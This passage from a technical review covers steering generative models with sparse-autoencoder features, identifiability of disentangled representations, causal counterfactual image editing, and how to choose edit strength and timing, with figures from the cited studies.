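The contrastive search raised the average target gain for every dictionary in every generator, but it did not reliably reduce change outside the target region. That change fell for 14 of 15 dictionaries in Nitro-1-PixArt and 8 of 15 in SANA-Sprint, but rose for all 15 in the teacher. In both SANA models, the single feature in the table also caused more change outside the region than the paired-image direction did, and had less of the intended effect inside it. Using a single sparse feature therefore doesn't by itself make an edit more isolated. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the search selects features by what activates them, whereas the side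 effects depend on what a feature's decoder direction adds to the model.

How they chose the edit strength affects both columns. For each case, they tried ten strengths from 0.05 to 1.5, kept the picture with the highest target gain, and measured LPIPS on that picture. The best of ten gains will usually be higher than the gain from a strength fixed in advance. They also ignored the surroundings when choosing, so a weaker edit might have kept most of the gain with less collateral change. They used SigLIP 2 to choose the feature, choose the strength and score the result, so a feature that raises SigLIP 2's scores without looking right to a person would do well at every step. They chose from the same strengths for the paired-image direction, so the comparison between directions is more reliable than the absolute gains.

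The dictionary can also limit how well edits work. In each generator, the three dictionaries with the fewest searchable features gave the weakest edits. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a wide choice of features. One dictionary for an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt explained 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% of its features.

### Removing a style, and editing the prompt instead

Xu and colleagues also used single features to remove artistic styles, such as watercolour. Instead of adding a fixed direction, they multiplied the feature's activity by a negative number wherever it exceeded a threshold. Among the settings that kept both other styles and object types recognisable at least 90% of the time, the best stopped a classifier from recognising the target style in 53.8% of pictures from SANA-Sprint and 44.0% from Nitro-1-PixArt. When they applied the rule for a different style,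 the figures were only 3.5% and 1.2%, which shows that the effect depends on the chosen feature and doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model. But the object test checked only the category, so a cat could turn into a different cat and still pass.

One can also edit the prompt's representation and leave the image generator's activations alone. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck et al., 2025) steers a diffusion model through its text encoder. *SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman et al., 2025) compares the sparse codes of prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing", keeps the entries that increase most, and adds them to the code for the word "woman". This can make one person in a picture laugh or wear glasses without changing the others. The method usually changes several entries, so it edits along a sparse direction rather than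 a single feature.

### The dispute over language models

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared sparse autoencoder features with other ways of making a language model mention a concept. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two sizes of Google's open-weight model Gemma 2. Each concept was the existing description of a feature in Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries. The edited model answered ordinary instructions, and another language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

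The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings a, b and c:

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0. More mentions of the concept therefore can't make up for ruined text.

Even a simple baseline beat the labelled features. It subtracts the average activation over 72 examples without the concept from the average over 72 examples with it, then adds the difference to the model's activations. Like the class-difference vector q, it needs only labels and two averages. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

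In their reply, Arad and colleagues argued that choosing features by their labels had led to the wrong ones. A label usually describes the text that activates a feature, and using their two scores, they found that few features both respond to a concept and produce it. Features in the first half of the network mostly respond to particular words, while features that produce particular words appear mainly in the last third.

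Arad and colleagues' output score tests this with little compute. They run the model once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature raised strongly. The score measures how probable and how highly ranked the feature's own words become as the next token. They compute these words from the decoder direction alone, without examples of the concept.

The table combines their results with those from *AxBench*, for two layers of the larger Gemma model. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced, learns one direction from labelled examples.

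| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Labelled features, as *AxBench* reports them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Labelled features, as Arad and colleagues re-ran them | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, keeping only output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered features with the scores in *AxBench*. Their own unfiltered run scored higher than *AxBench* reported, possibly because it used different instructions or because the rating model was inconsistent. Compared with that run, filtering multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filter also drops the concepts whose features fail it, while the other methods were scored on all 500. The result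 shows that the output score helps identify useful features, but filtering doesn't help with a concept that has no passing feature.

Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) replaced the labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they measured how much of a post activated it and looked for the tag that this activity predicted best. A feature matched a tag well if it was active on most posts with the tag and few without it. After applying a low threshold on Arad's output score, they kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag per forum, and tuned the edit strength separately for each feature.

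With these features, edits for several forums scored about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, but still below prompting, which itself did better with the simpler labels. The edit and LoRA scores aren't directly comparable, because the LoRA score comes from the original 500 concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen picked topics that the dictionary represented well. Their work shows how well good features can perform, but not how often an editor will find one for a given concept.

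When they removed the output score from the selection, the results changed only modestly, which complicates Arad's explanation. Features chosen only for how well they responded to a topic usually produced it too, probably because the tags tested response more strictly than the automatic descriptions did. If so, poor labels explain part of the weak result in *AxBench*, and the gap between responding and producing may be smaller for broad topics than for individual words.

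These edits were rated almost as highly as prompting for including the concept, so most of the remaining gap must come from lower fluency and poorer instruction following, which are forms of collateral change. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature editing "controlled damage" and recommend it more for research than for products. Prompting is the better choice for someone who only wants text about baseball.

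### Does sparsity make edits cleaner?

The usual argument for sparse features is that moving one of a few active features should disturb less than moving a dense vector. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (May 2026) tested part of this argument in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*. They trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the penalty on feature activity. An L1 penalty adds up the activities, so it pushes each activity down with constant force until it reaches zero. An L2 penalty adds up their squares, so its push weakens as an activity shrinks, which tends to leave many features slightly active.

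The task was to write a path through a small grid with walls. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas wanted to steer three language models towards short, safe or long paths, where a safe path stays away from walls. They first computed the average code cₖ for each class of path. Then they moved the current code z in small steps to increase

P(target) = e^(−‖z − c_target‖²) / Σₖ e^(−‖z − cₖ‖²),

which brings z closer to the target's average than to the others. They measured drift as the change in the code's normalised distance to the classes they were not targeting. The L2 codes drifted more in every model and for every target, by up to 4.9 times, although both kinds of code reached the target about equally well. The largest ratio occurred with the stronger of two penalties. The main experiments used the weaker one, where the advantage of L1 was smaller.

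This supports sparsity only indirectly. The edit moved the whole code, so it doesn't show the effect of changing one feature. The drift is also a distance inside the autoencoder, so the comparison doesn't show whether the L2 paths were any worse. A related test did measure the paths, comparing the sparse version with a dense one that applied the same method directly to the model's activations, without an autoencoder. The sparse version did modestly better on one model, Qwen3-4B. It produced successful short paths 55.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the dense version, and broke the rules of the grid in 21.0% of cases, compared with 26.7%.

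Jørgensen and Hansen found that very sparse dictionaries, with about ten features active per token, steered no better than less sparse ones. The two results are compatible, since some sparsity may help to separate attributes, with little further benefit once only a small share of the features is active.

### Label, examples and effect

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that strengthening a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" in Qwen3-1.7B removed disclaimers rather than adding them. The label fits the feature's strongest examples, which were passages in which an AI says that it is only an AI. Without the edit, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. When the researchers added the feature's direction with a strength of 500, the model often answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent.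 At 1,000, none of the answers contained a disclaimer. In Gemma-2-2B, lowering a similar feature replaced the disclaimer with a fluent "we". A search through 50 features in Qwen found no other coherent change of voice, but this doesn't show that such changes are rare, because edits strong enough to change the voice had already degraded the text.

The effect of an edit can also depend on which other features the editor changes. Lowering any one of three features in Qwen left its recipes intact, but lowering all three together produced sentences with placeholders in place of ingredients.

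An editor therefore has three things to check before relying on a feature. One is its label, a description that a person or program wrote, usually after seeing a few examples. A fair test is whether someone who has read only the label can predict which new samples will activate the feature. If they can't, the label is wrong or too vague, but the feature may still be useful.

The activating examples show what the feature responds to. They should include weak activations as well as the strongest ones, and the editor should look for samples that have the attribute but leave the feature inactive. Passing this test is only weak evidence that editing the feature will change the attribute. Xu and colleagues paired each picture with nudity with each picture without it, using 118 new pictures, and a single feature from one of their dictionaries scored the picture with nudity higher in 98% of the pairs.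 They used the feature only to detect nudity, so the result doesn't show whether changing it would add or remove any.

An editor can learn what a feature does to the output only by editing it. In a language model, the output score can first narrow the list of features, which takes one run per feature. The editor should then raise and lower each remaining feature at several strengths, on samples with and without the target attribute, and inspect the full outputs. Adding a random direction of the same length gives a baseline for how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all. The editor should also test features with poor labels, since a feature can produce a concept without responding to it, as Arad's "hair" feature does.

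## When the other features can stay fixed

Better methods can reduce unwanted changes to other features, but part of the problem lies in the data. The training data alone do not determine which units a model should have, and when attributes occur together in the data, a model may fit the data better by mixing them. For some edits, the other features should change anyway.

### What isolation requires

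Suppose every picture x comes from a list of factors s = (s₁, …, s_d), such as hair colour, head angle and age, through some function g, so that x = g(s). A trained decoder produces the same pictures from its own latent units z, so each setting of the units corresponds to a setting of the factors, s = h(z). Unit k is isolated if, from any starting point, moving z_k changes exactly one factor, meaning that exactly one of the derivatives ∂s₁/∂z_k, …, ∂s_d/∂z_k is non-zero. If every unit is isolated and each factor has its own unit, the representation is disentangled.

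This definition does not fix the order or scale of the units. Any unit could encode hair colour, for example, and its values could run from dark to light or from light to dark. The factors are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them up to order and scale. A guarantee of isolation is therefore an identifiability theorem, which gives assumptions under which every model that fits the data has isolated units.

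### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no such guarantee exists without assumptions about both the model and the data. For two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, infinitely many invertible transformations make every new variable depend on every old one without changing the joint distribution.

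Two Gaussians are enough to see why. Let z₁ control hair colour and z₂ head angle, and let both be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

z̃₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

z̃₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Each new variable has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so the new pair has the same distribution as the old one. Now build a second decoder that undoes the rotation and then applies the original decoder. It generates the same pictures with the same probabilities. But undoing the rotation gives

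z₁ = (z̃₁ − z̃₂)/√2

z₂ = (z̃₁ + z̃₂)/√2

so raising z̃₁ by 2 raises both z₁ and z₂ by 2/√2, or about 1.41. The hair and the head angle change together.

The joint density of two such Gaussians is a round hill that rotation leaves unchanged. Most distributions lack this symmetry, so the general construction first converts them to Gaussians. It replaces each latent value with its percentile, and each percentile with the matching Gaussian value. It then rotates the results with a matrix that has no zero entries and reverses the two conversions. This method also works for uniform variables, and each suitable rotation gives a different mixture of the latents.

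A method trained only on pictures cannot distinguish the two decoders. If its units isolate one decoder's variables, they mix the other's, and training on more pictures of the same kind doesn't help. However, the theorem covers arbitrary generators, and real data may have structure that rules most of them out. A method can succeed if it is biased toward certain solutions and the true factors happen to be among them.

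### How often label-free training succeeds

Locatello and colleagues then tested how well existing methods work in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using the β-VAE and five related methods on seven sets of simple pictures with known factors. They ran each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength, and scored the models on six measures of disentanglement.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, so a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

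Locatello and colleagues found no way to recognise a good run without labels. Reconstruction error and other label-free quantities were not consistently related to the disentanglement scores. The researchers also chose settings on one data set and used them on another. These settings matched or beat a randomly picked model 59.3% of the time with the same type of score, and 54.9% of the time when the type of score changed too. Even with the same data and type of score, they did so only 80.7% of the time when the random seed changed.

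They also found that as the penalty pushing the units towards independence grew, the units became less correlated in the noisy codes sampled during training. But with most methods, the units became more correlated in the encoder's mean code, which an editor would normally start from when editing a real photograph.

These results cover only variational autoencoders trained on simple pictures, with penalty strengths fixed in advance. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and found that the scores differ systematically in which models they rate as disentangled. A high score on one measure is therefore weak evidence that any particular unit is isolated.

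### Correlated attributes

The impossibility theorem deals with independent factors, for which a disentangled model is one of many that fit equally well. When factors are correlated, a disentangled model can fit worse than a mixed one. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) proved that, under mild smoothness conditions, a model whose units are independent by design, as in a standard variational autoencoder, can match such data perfectly only if its units mix the factors. If each unit carried one factor, the model would generate the factors independently, including in combinations that hardly occur in the data.

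Take two factors c₁ and c₂, each with variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. Independent units z₁ and z₂ with variance 1 reproduce them if

c₁ = z₁

c₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂

Moving z₁ changes both factors, while moving z₂ changes only c₂. Rotating the units gives other solutions, such as c₁ = 0.95z₁ + 0.32z₂ and c₂ = 0.95z₁ − 0.32z₂, in which both units change both factors. Because c₁ and c₂ are correlated, a model of this kind can't be fully disentangled. If each unit changed a different factor, c₁ and c₂ would be independent. But editing only c₂ requires just one unit that changes c₂ alone, and z₂ in the first solution is such a unit.

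Träuble and colleagues tested this on pictures of a coloured object in a room, with object size and viewing angle strongly correlated. They trained 180 models using the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues. Even the model with the best disentanglement score had two units that each mixed size with angle. Changing one unit varied size and angle together in their usual combinations, while changing the other moved them away from those combinations.

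They also measured how hard it was to separate each pair of factors, averaged over all the models. The score was 0.38 for size and angle, against a median of 0.09 for the uncorrelated pairs. It fell to 0.26 and then 0.13 as they weakened the correlation, and to 0.08 with no correlation. The effect was much smaller on two other data sets, at 0.17 against 0.13 and 0.20 against 0.16. Standard scores, which average over all the factors, were not enough to reveal the problem.

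The best model could still reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never appeared in training, and their codes continued the pattern of the codes for combinations that did appear. An editor could therefore produce such a combination by moving both mixed units in the right proportion, but would first have to find that proportion.

### Labels and paired pictures

A few labels can reveal how the units mix the factors. In the two-Gaussian example, if the true hair colour z₁ is known for some pictures, a linear regression of z₁ on the rotated units gives weights of 0.71 and −0.71, which reveal the rotation. Träuble and colleagues did much the same with 100 pictures labelled for size and angle. They found the two units that carried most of the information and replaced them with linear predictions of the factors. The score for size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels reduced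 it only to 0.15. The linear correction failed when the mixture involved more than two units or when a factor had no natural order, as with colour names. It also needs labels for both factors, so it cannot correct for a correlated attribute that nobody has labelled.

Paired pictures are an alternative to labels. Träuble and colleagues used pairs that differed in exactly one factor, without telling the model which one. For each pair, training compares the two codes unit by unit, treats the units that differ most as changed, and gives both pictures the average value on each of the other units. The rotated decoder no longer fits, because two pictures that differ only in hair colour differ on both of its units. Models trained this way often reached a perfect disentanglement score, even when size and angle were strongly correlated.

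Pairs of images that differ in only a few features exist for some attributes but not others. Neighbouring video frames often differ this little, and a photographer can take two pictures of someone a few seconds apart, with and without glasses. This doesn't work for age, because two photographs taken thirty years apart also differ in many other ways.

### Orthogonal influence

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, June 2026) gives a guarantee that requires no labels or pairs. It replaces assumptions about how factors are distributed with an assumption about how they affect the picture. If Δᵢ is the list of pixel changes caused by a small change in factor i, then Δᵢ·Δⱼ must be zero for any two different factors, at every setting of the factors. The trained decoder must satisfy the same condition.

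This excludes most rotations. Let a and b be the perpendicular pixel changes caused by two units. After a 45-degree rotation, the new units cause changes proportional to a + b and b − a, and

(a + b)·(b − a) = b·b − a·a.

This is zero only if a and b have the same length, meaning that the two units affect the picture equally strongly. In that case, the rotation is still possible, and ruling it out requires another assumption.

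Simon and colleagues proved that orthogonal influence makes the factors identifiable if they are independent and at most one is Gaussian. They also proved that correlated factors are still identifiable if every combination of their values can occur. The model's units may then be correlated too, which avoids the conflict that Träuble and colleagues found. Both results also require that different factor settings always give different pictures and that the mapping from settings to pictures is very smooth. A further technical condition excludes effects that appear only when several factors change together.

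Their example of a ball on a rectangular field shows why all combinations must be possible. Someone could describe the ball's position by length and width coordinates or by distance and angle from a fixed point, and both descriptions satisfy orthogonal influence. But every length can occur with every width, whereas the greatest distances occur only at angles towards a corner, so the theorem selects length and width. On a round field, each extreme length would occur with only one width, so the guarantee would no longer apply to length and width.

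Photographs of faces fail several of these conditions:

- Lightening the hair and turning up the lamp both brighten the same pixels, so their effects are not perpendicular.
- CelebA has no women with beards, so not every combination of gender and beard occurs. A mere correlation, such as the one between glasses and age, would be acceptable.
- If a hat hides the hair, pictures with different hair colours can be identical.
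- Glasses are either present or absent, while the theorem needs factors that vary continuously.

Simon and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Models trained without the orthogonality rule fitted the data just as well but did not recover the factors. Models trained with the rule often recovered them almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were independent. Enforcing the rule efficiently on high-dimensional data such as large images is still an open problem.

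Their work also helps explain why label-free methods sometimes succeed. A variational autoencoder normally adds noise to each latent unit separately, and earlier work had shown that this pushes the decoder towards orthogonal influence. Simon and colleagues used a more flexible kind of noise that removes this push but keeps the pressure towards independent units. The disentanglement score of a β-VAE then fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on the simple shapes of dSprites, and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3D scenes. The theory is compatible with the impossibility theorem, although they present it as a challenge, because orthogonal influence is the kind of extra assumption that the theorem requires.

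### Mechanistic independence

In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) also defined factors by their effects on the picture. They proved a separate identifiability theorem for each of several conditions. None of these theorems requires the factors to be uncorrelated, though each factor must be free to vary at least slightly on its own.

| Condition | What it requires of the factors | What breaks it in pictures |
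|---|---|---|
| Separate pixels | No two factors affect the same pixel | Shadows, reflections, transparency, or one object partly hiding another |
| Additive effects | The picture is a sum of parts, one for each factor | Usually the same, though transparency is allowed if colours add exactly |
| Partial overlap | Two factors may share pixels, but neither one's pixels lie entirely within the other's | An object visible only through its reflection |
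| Sparsest description | Mixing the factors always increases the number of links between units and pixels | Heavy overlap; if each factor is a single number, more than half the pixels must be shared |

The trained model must satisfy the same condition as the true factors. It must also be impossible to split any true factor into smaller parts that satisfy the condition, since a model could otherwise recombine those parts in its own way. The theorem for partial overlap also requires the trained decoder to have no more links between units and pixels than the true generator. The theorem for additive effects also requires that the other factors cannot reproduce the curvature of one factor's effect.

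An image of separate objects on a plain background could meet these conditions, but the eyeglasses edit does not. Turning the head changes the whole face, including the pixels that the glasses occupy, so the two factors neither use separate pixels nor overlap only partly. Their effects aren't additive either, because the glasses move with the head. Choosing the sparsest description doesn't separate the factors, since a unit that turned the head and added faint glasses would affect no more pixels than one that only turned the head.

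Matthes and colleagues tested a penalty on shared pixels, using synthetic data with two, three or five groups of factors. Training with the penalty recovered the groups reliably when they shared few output values, but was more likely to get stuck as the overlap grew. Neither these theorems nor orthogonal influence covers ordinary portraits, so anyone editing them has to rely on labels or pairs and test each edit.

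### Conditioning on a unit and intervening on it

Setting a variable to a value can mean conditioning or intervening. Conditioning on c₁ = 1 keeps only the samples in which c₁ happens to be 1. Intervening, written do(c₁ = 1), replaces the process that normally determines c₁ with the constant 1 and leaves every other process unchanged.

For the two factors with correlation 0.8, conditioning on c₁ being one standard deviation higher raises the average of c₂ by 0.8 standard deviations. The effect of intervening on c₁ depends on why they are correlated. If c₁ causes c₂ and nothing else connects them, raising c₁ by one standard deviation also raises the average of c₂ by 0.8 standard deviations. If c₂ causes c₁, or something else causes both, c₂ doesn't change, but the data look the same in all three cases.

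Clamping a unit in a restricted Boltzmann machine and resampling the rest is conditioning. Write h* for the clamped unit and r for the other hidden units. Gibbs sampling alternates between drawing v from P(v | r, h* = 1) and drawing r from P(r | v, h* = 1). Those are the conditional distributions of

P(v, r | h* = 1) = P(v, r, h* = 1) / P(h* = 1),

so the chain eventually samples from this distribution, which is the model's ordinary distribution restricted to cases where h* is 1. The energy function contains no causal direction that could make it anything else. A weight between a pixel and a hidden unit works the same way in both directions.

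Attributes correlated with the class therefore drift when the class is changed. Suppose again that 60% of people with glasses are old and 20% of people without them are, that the machine has learned these proportions, and that its released unit exactly tracks whether a face has glasses. If an editor starts many chains from typical faces without glasses and flips the unit, 20% of the faces are old at first, and the share moves towards 60% as sampling continues. Stopping early limits this drift but does not prevent it.

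Even the first picture after the flip may look slightly older, because the released unit's weights tend to follow the class-difference vector q, which includes a small age-related component.

An editor with age labels could prevent much of the drift by treating the four combinations of age and glasses as four classes. The procedure for several classes then needs three released units, and the editor can move a sample from "young without glasses" to "young with glasses". The edit still conditions on the class, which now includes the age group. Attributes without labels can still drift.

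In a variational autoencoder or adversarial network, the editor changes one input to the decoder, keeps the others fixed and computes the picture. This is an intervention on the model's own computation. The inputs are independent in the standard design, so conditioning on one would not change the others either. Unwanted changes to other features come from the unit's own effect on the picture. Resampling less will not prevent them, so the editor needs a better unit or direction.

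### When the other features should change

If ageing turns hair grey, a picture of a 40-year-old edited to look 70 should usually have greyer hair. A causal counterfactual shows how this person would look if they were 70, so an age edit that leaves the hair unchanged is wrong as a counterfactual. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) follows the standard procedure for working out such a counterfactual.

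An invented example shows the three steps. Let A be a person's age and G the greyness of their hair, from 0 to 1. Greyness follows G = 0.01A + u, where u is a personal tendency to go grey that averages zero. The person is 40 and has a greyness of 0.5.

1. Abduction: work out what is particular to this person. Here u = 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.
2. Action: set the age to 70 and leave u alone.
3. Prediction: compute the consequences. The new greyness is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8.

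An isolated edit would leave greyness at 0.5. Conditioning on an age of 70 would give 0.7 on average, which is typical for that age. Only the counterfactual both ages the hair and keeps this person's tendency to go grey early.

The direction of causation also matters. Dyeing the hair intervenes on G and leaves the person's age at 40, whereas conditioning on hair with no grey would select younger people.

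In a causal counterfactual, the features that the target attribute affects should change, and the rest should stay fixed. Changing only the target attribute is a reasonable goal for glasses, which affect little beyond what they cover or shade. It can also be useful for age, for instance to test how a face classifier responds to wrinkles alone, but the edited image doesn't show how the person would look at 70.

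### What causal image editors assume

Causal image editing needs labelled attributes and a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Someone usually has to draw this graph. Rasal and colleagues' graph for celebrity photographs has an arrow from smiling to an open mouth, because they assume that smiling opens the mouth. Smiling, an open mouth and glasses all affect the picture.

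The method runs a diffusion model backwards from the photograph to noise, using the original attributes. It then changes the attributes and runs the model forwards from the same noise. An additional code preserves high-level characteristics of the person. In one comparison at equal guidance, adding this code reduced the visible change from a glasses edit, measured by LPIPS, from 0.171 to 0.096. A classifier's F1 score for whether the glasses had changed as requested fell slightly, from 99.1 to 96.9.

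In early experiments, smile edits sometimes removed hair or glasses. Rasal and colleagues reduced this by adding gender, lipstick, baldness and hats as causes of the image and holding them fixed. The causal graph therefore has to include attributes that are correlated with the target, even if the editor doesn't intend to change them.

*Causal-Adapter* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), first released in September 2025, adds a causal graph to a text-to-image model without retraining the model. For each attribute, it learns a function that predicts the attribute from its direct causes, plus noise. After an edit, it recomputes the affected attributes and passes them to the image model through special words in the prompt. For faces, age and gender each have arrows to beard and baldness, so changing a person's gender can change their beard, but adding a beard should not change their gender. In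 one example of adding a beard to a woman, a simpler version of the adapter also gave her masculine features, while the full version produced a bearded woman.

Tong and colleagues tested how much the graph matters on simulated pictures of a pendulum, a light and a shadow, where physics determines the right answer. The table shows the average error after moving the light.

| Graph | Error in pendulum angle | Error in shadow length |
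|---|---|---|
| None | 0.183 | 0.235 |
| One with a wrong arrow | 0.040 | 0.104 |
| Correct | 0.035 | 0.051 |

Without a graph, moving the light also moved the pendulum, because the two were correlated in training. The wrong arrow doubled the error in the shadow's length but had little effect on the pendulum. Such errors can't be measured for faces, because nobody has pictures of the same person with a different age or gender and the other changes that would follow. A classifier can check whether an edited face looks older, but not whether the beard should have changed. *Causal-Adapter* can also learn the graph from the data, and on the pendulum pictures it found more of the true arrows than rival methods. That task has only four variables, so the result is weak evidence that it would find the right graph for faces.

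### Why a correct graph is not enough

Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, explain that the data may leave a counterfactual undetermined even when the graph is right. In the greyness example, suppose the distribution of u is symmetric around zero. A rule that uses 0.01A + u below the age of 60 and 0.01A − u from 60 on then gives the same distribution of greyness at every age as the original rule, so no collection of single photographs can distinguish the two. But for the same person at 70, the original rule predicts 0.8 and the second predicts 0.6.

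For single-number attributes, three assumptions together determine the answer: the graph is known, the noise terms of different attributes are independent, and each attribute always increases with its own noise term. The last assumption excludes the second rule, under which a person who greys early would become one who greys late at 60. This assumption is plausible for hair, but population data cannot confirm it because it is about individuals.

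The picture as a whole is harder because it also depends on thousands of values that no attribute describes, such as the exact shape of a nose or the folds of a brain. The "always increases" assumption can be extended to many dimensions, but the model must satisfy it during training. Running a ready-made diffusion model backwards finds noise that roughly reproduces the photograph, but that noise isn't guaranteed to represent the same person once the attributes change. Rasal and colleagues acknowledge that their model is not identifiable, so different noise or codes could explain the same photograph and lead to different counterfactuals.

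Vishnubhatla and colleagues therefore asked whether the backward run is useful. Their alternative, a direct method, starts from the original picture and repeatedly adds the difference between the model's outputs for the new and old attributes. They compared the two methods on celebrity photographs, using the same model. For age edits, the classifier scores were almost equal, at 0.86 for the backward run and 0.87 for the direct method, but the average LPIPS distance from the original was 0.37 for the backward run and 0.08 for the direct method. For baldness, the direct method mostly failed, scoring 0.04 against 0.41 for the backward run.

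They also edited brain scans to enlarge the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces at the centre of the brain. The backward run achieved 82% of the requested enlargement, compared with 47% for the direct method. But when they enlarged the ventricles and then restored the original volume, the LPIPS distance between the final and original scans was 0.43 for the backward run and 0.05 for the direct method. The backward run also produced unstable results for 15 of 273 scans, and the direct method for none.

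## Choosing the strength and path of an edit

Moving even a well-isolated unit too far can spoil the generated picture. Training shapes a decoder's output only for the latent values used in training. In a generator with standard Gaussian inputs, about 95% of those values lie between −2 and 2. A value of 8 is almost never sampled, so training has not shaped the output there.

Combinations of values have a normal range too. Suppose two internal values of a generator each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A value of 2 is not unusual for either one alone. But when one is −2, the other averages −1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so setting it to 2 puts it six standard deviations above that average. A unit's usable range therefore depends on the sample's other values, and a strength that suits one face may ruin another. Leaving the normal range also weakens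 any claim about how the model works.

### How variety in the data limits an edit

Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "Steerability" of Generative Adversarial Networks*, measured how far edits can go in BigGAN, a generator trained on photographs of 1,000 categories of object. They moved along directions in the latent space instead of changing single units. To find the direction for zooming, for example, they generated a picture G(z), enlarged it with ordinary image processing, and looked for the vector w that brought G(z + αw) closest to the enlarged picture, on average over many z and α. This method needs no labels, and they used the same w for every category.

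Each direction worked only over a limited range. Zooming in on a Persian cat enlarged it to a certain size, after which a larger α had no effect. Zooming out eventually made the picture unrealistic. Shifting could move the most common position of an object's centre from the middle of the picture to anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 of the picture's width or height. Image quality fell when the requested vertical shift exceeded 150 pixels or the requested zoom exceeded eight times.

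The limits also varied by category. One colour direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red, and another reddened jellyfish but not goldfinches. Jahanian and colleagues suspected that this happened because the training photographs show sports cars in many colours but almost all fire engines in red. To test this, they sampled 100 categories and compared how much an attribute varied in the training photographs with how far the edit could move its average in generated pictures. The correlation was 0.59 for brightness, 0.39 for vertical position, 0.37 for zoom and 0.28 for horizontal position. Robins, for instance, vary little in size in the photographs, and zooming changed them less than it changed laptops, which vary a lot.

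Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about a third of the variance between categories, so other things must matter too. An experiment with handwritten digits gives better evidence that the data are a cause. Adding shifted, zoomed and otherwise transformed digits to the training set let the edits go further before the digits became patchy, and training the generator and the direction together helped more. However, none of the study's methods gave realistic edits on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

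The limit is not absolute either, since another generator, StyleGAN, could produce green faces, which do not occur in its training data. Still, before increasing the strength, an editor should check how much the target attribute varies among similar training examples. If it hardly varies, more varied training data may help more than a stronger edit.

### One strength for each unit

Past a certain strength, making an edit stronger can add damage without bringing the picture closer to the target. In the red-dress edit mentioned earlier, Xu and colleagues used feature 5824 of one of their dictionaries. Raising its strength from 0.15 to 0.30 of the typical activation length brought the dress no closer to the request but nearly doubled the visible change outside the dress. This is a single picture, but the pattern is easy to explain. A dress can only become so red, while a longer vector keeps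 increasing the disturbance that later layers spread to the rest of the picture.

The point where this happens differs between units and attributes, so using one strength for all of them works badly. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, measured this effect in diffusion language models, which start from masked or scrambled text and refine all positions together over many steps. They steered sentiment, topic and style in seven tasks, covering each attribute alone and every combination. For each task, they tried strengths from 1 to 20 and rejected those that damaged the text too much.

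Using one strength for all seven tasks, instead of the best strength for each, lowered a classifier's confidence in the target by an average of 1.4 to 9.2 percentage points, depending on the model, and by 50.9 points in the worst case. The shared strength has to be low enough for the task whose text degrades most easily, so it is too low for most of the others.

When an editor tries several strengths for a unit and keeps the best one, its measured score tends to be too high, because the best result in a sweep is partly luck. Suppose ten strengths work equally well, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the ten measurements will be about 1.5 points too high on average. An editor can avoid this bias by choosing the strength on one set of samples and measuring the result on another. Someone who wants a single good picture can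 try several strengths and keep the best picture, but its score overstates how well the unit works at any fixed strength.

### When to apply the edit

In a model that generates in steps, the editor can also vary the strength over time. In a May 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on four diffusion language models and recorded when the features for each attribute became active. In MDLM, topic features completed half of their growth in the first 2% of the steps, while sentiment features took 23%. In DREAM, all the growth came in the last quarter of the steps.

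They therefore concentrated the edit where the attribute was forming. They divided the steps into blocks and measured the share f_b of the total growth that fell in each block b. The strength in that block is

α_b = α × f_b / (largest f).

If the shares in four blocks are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the strengths are α, α/2, α/6 and 0.

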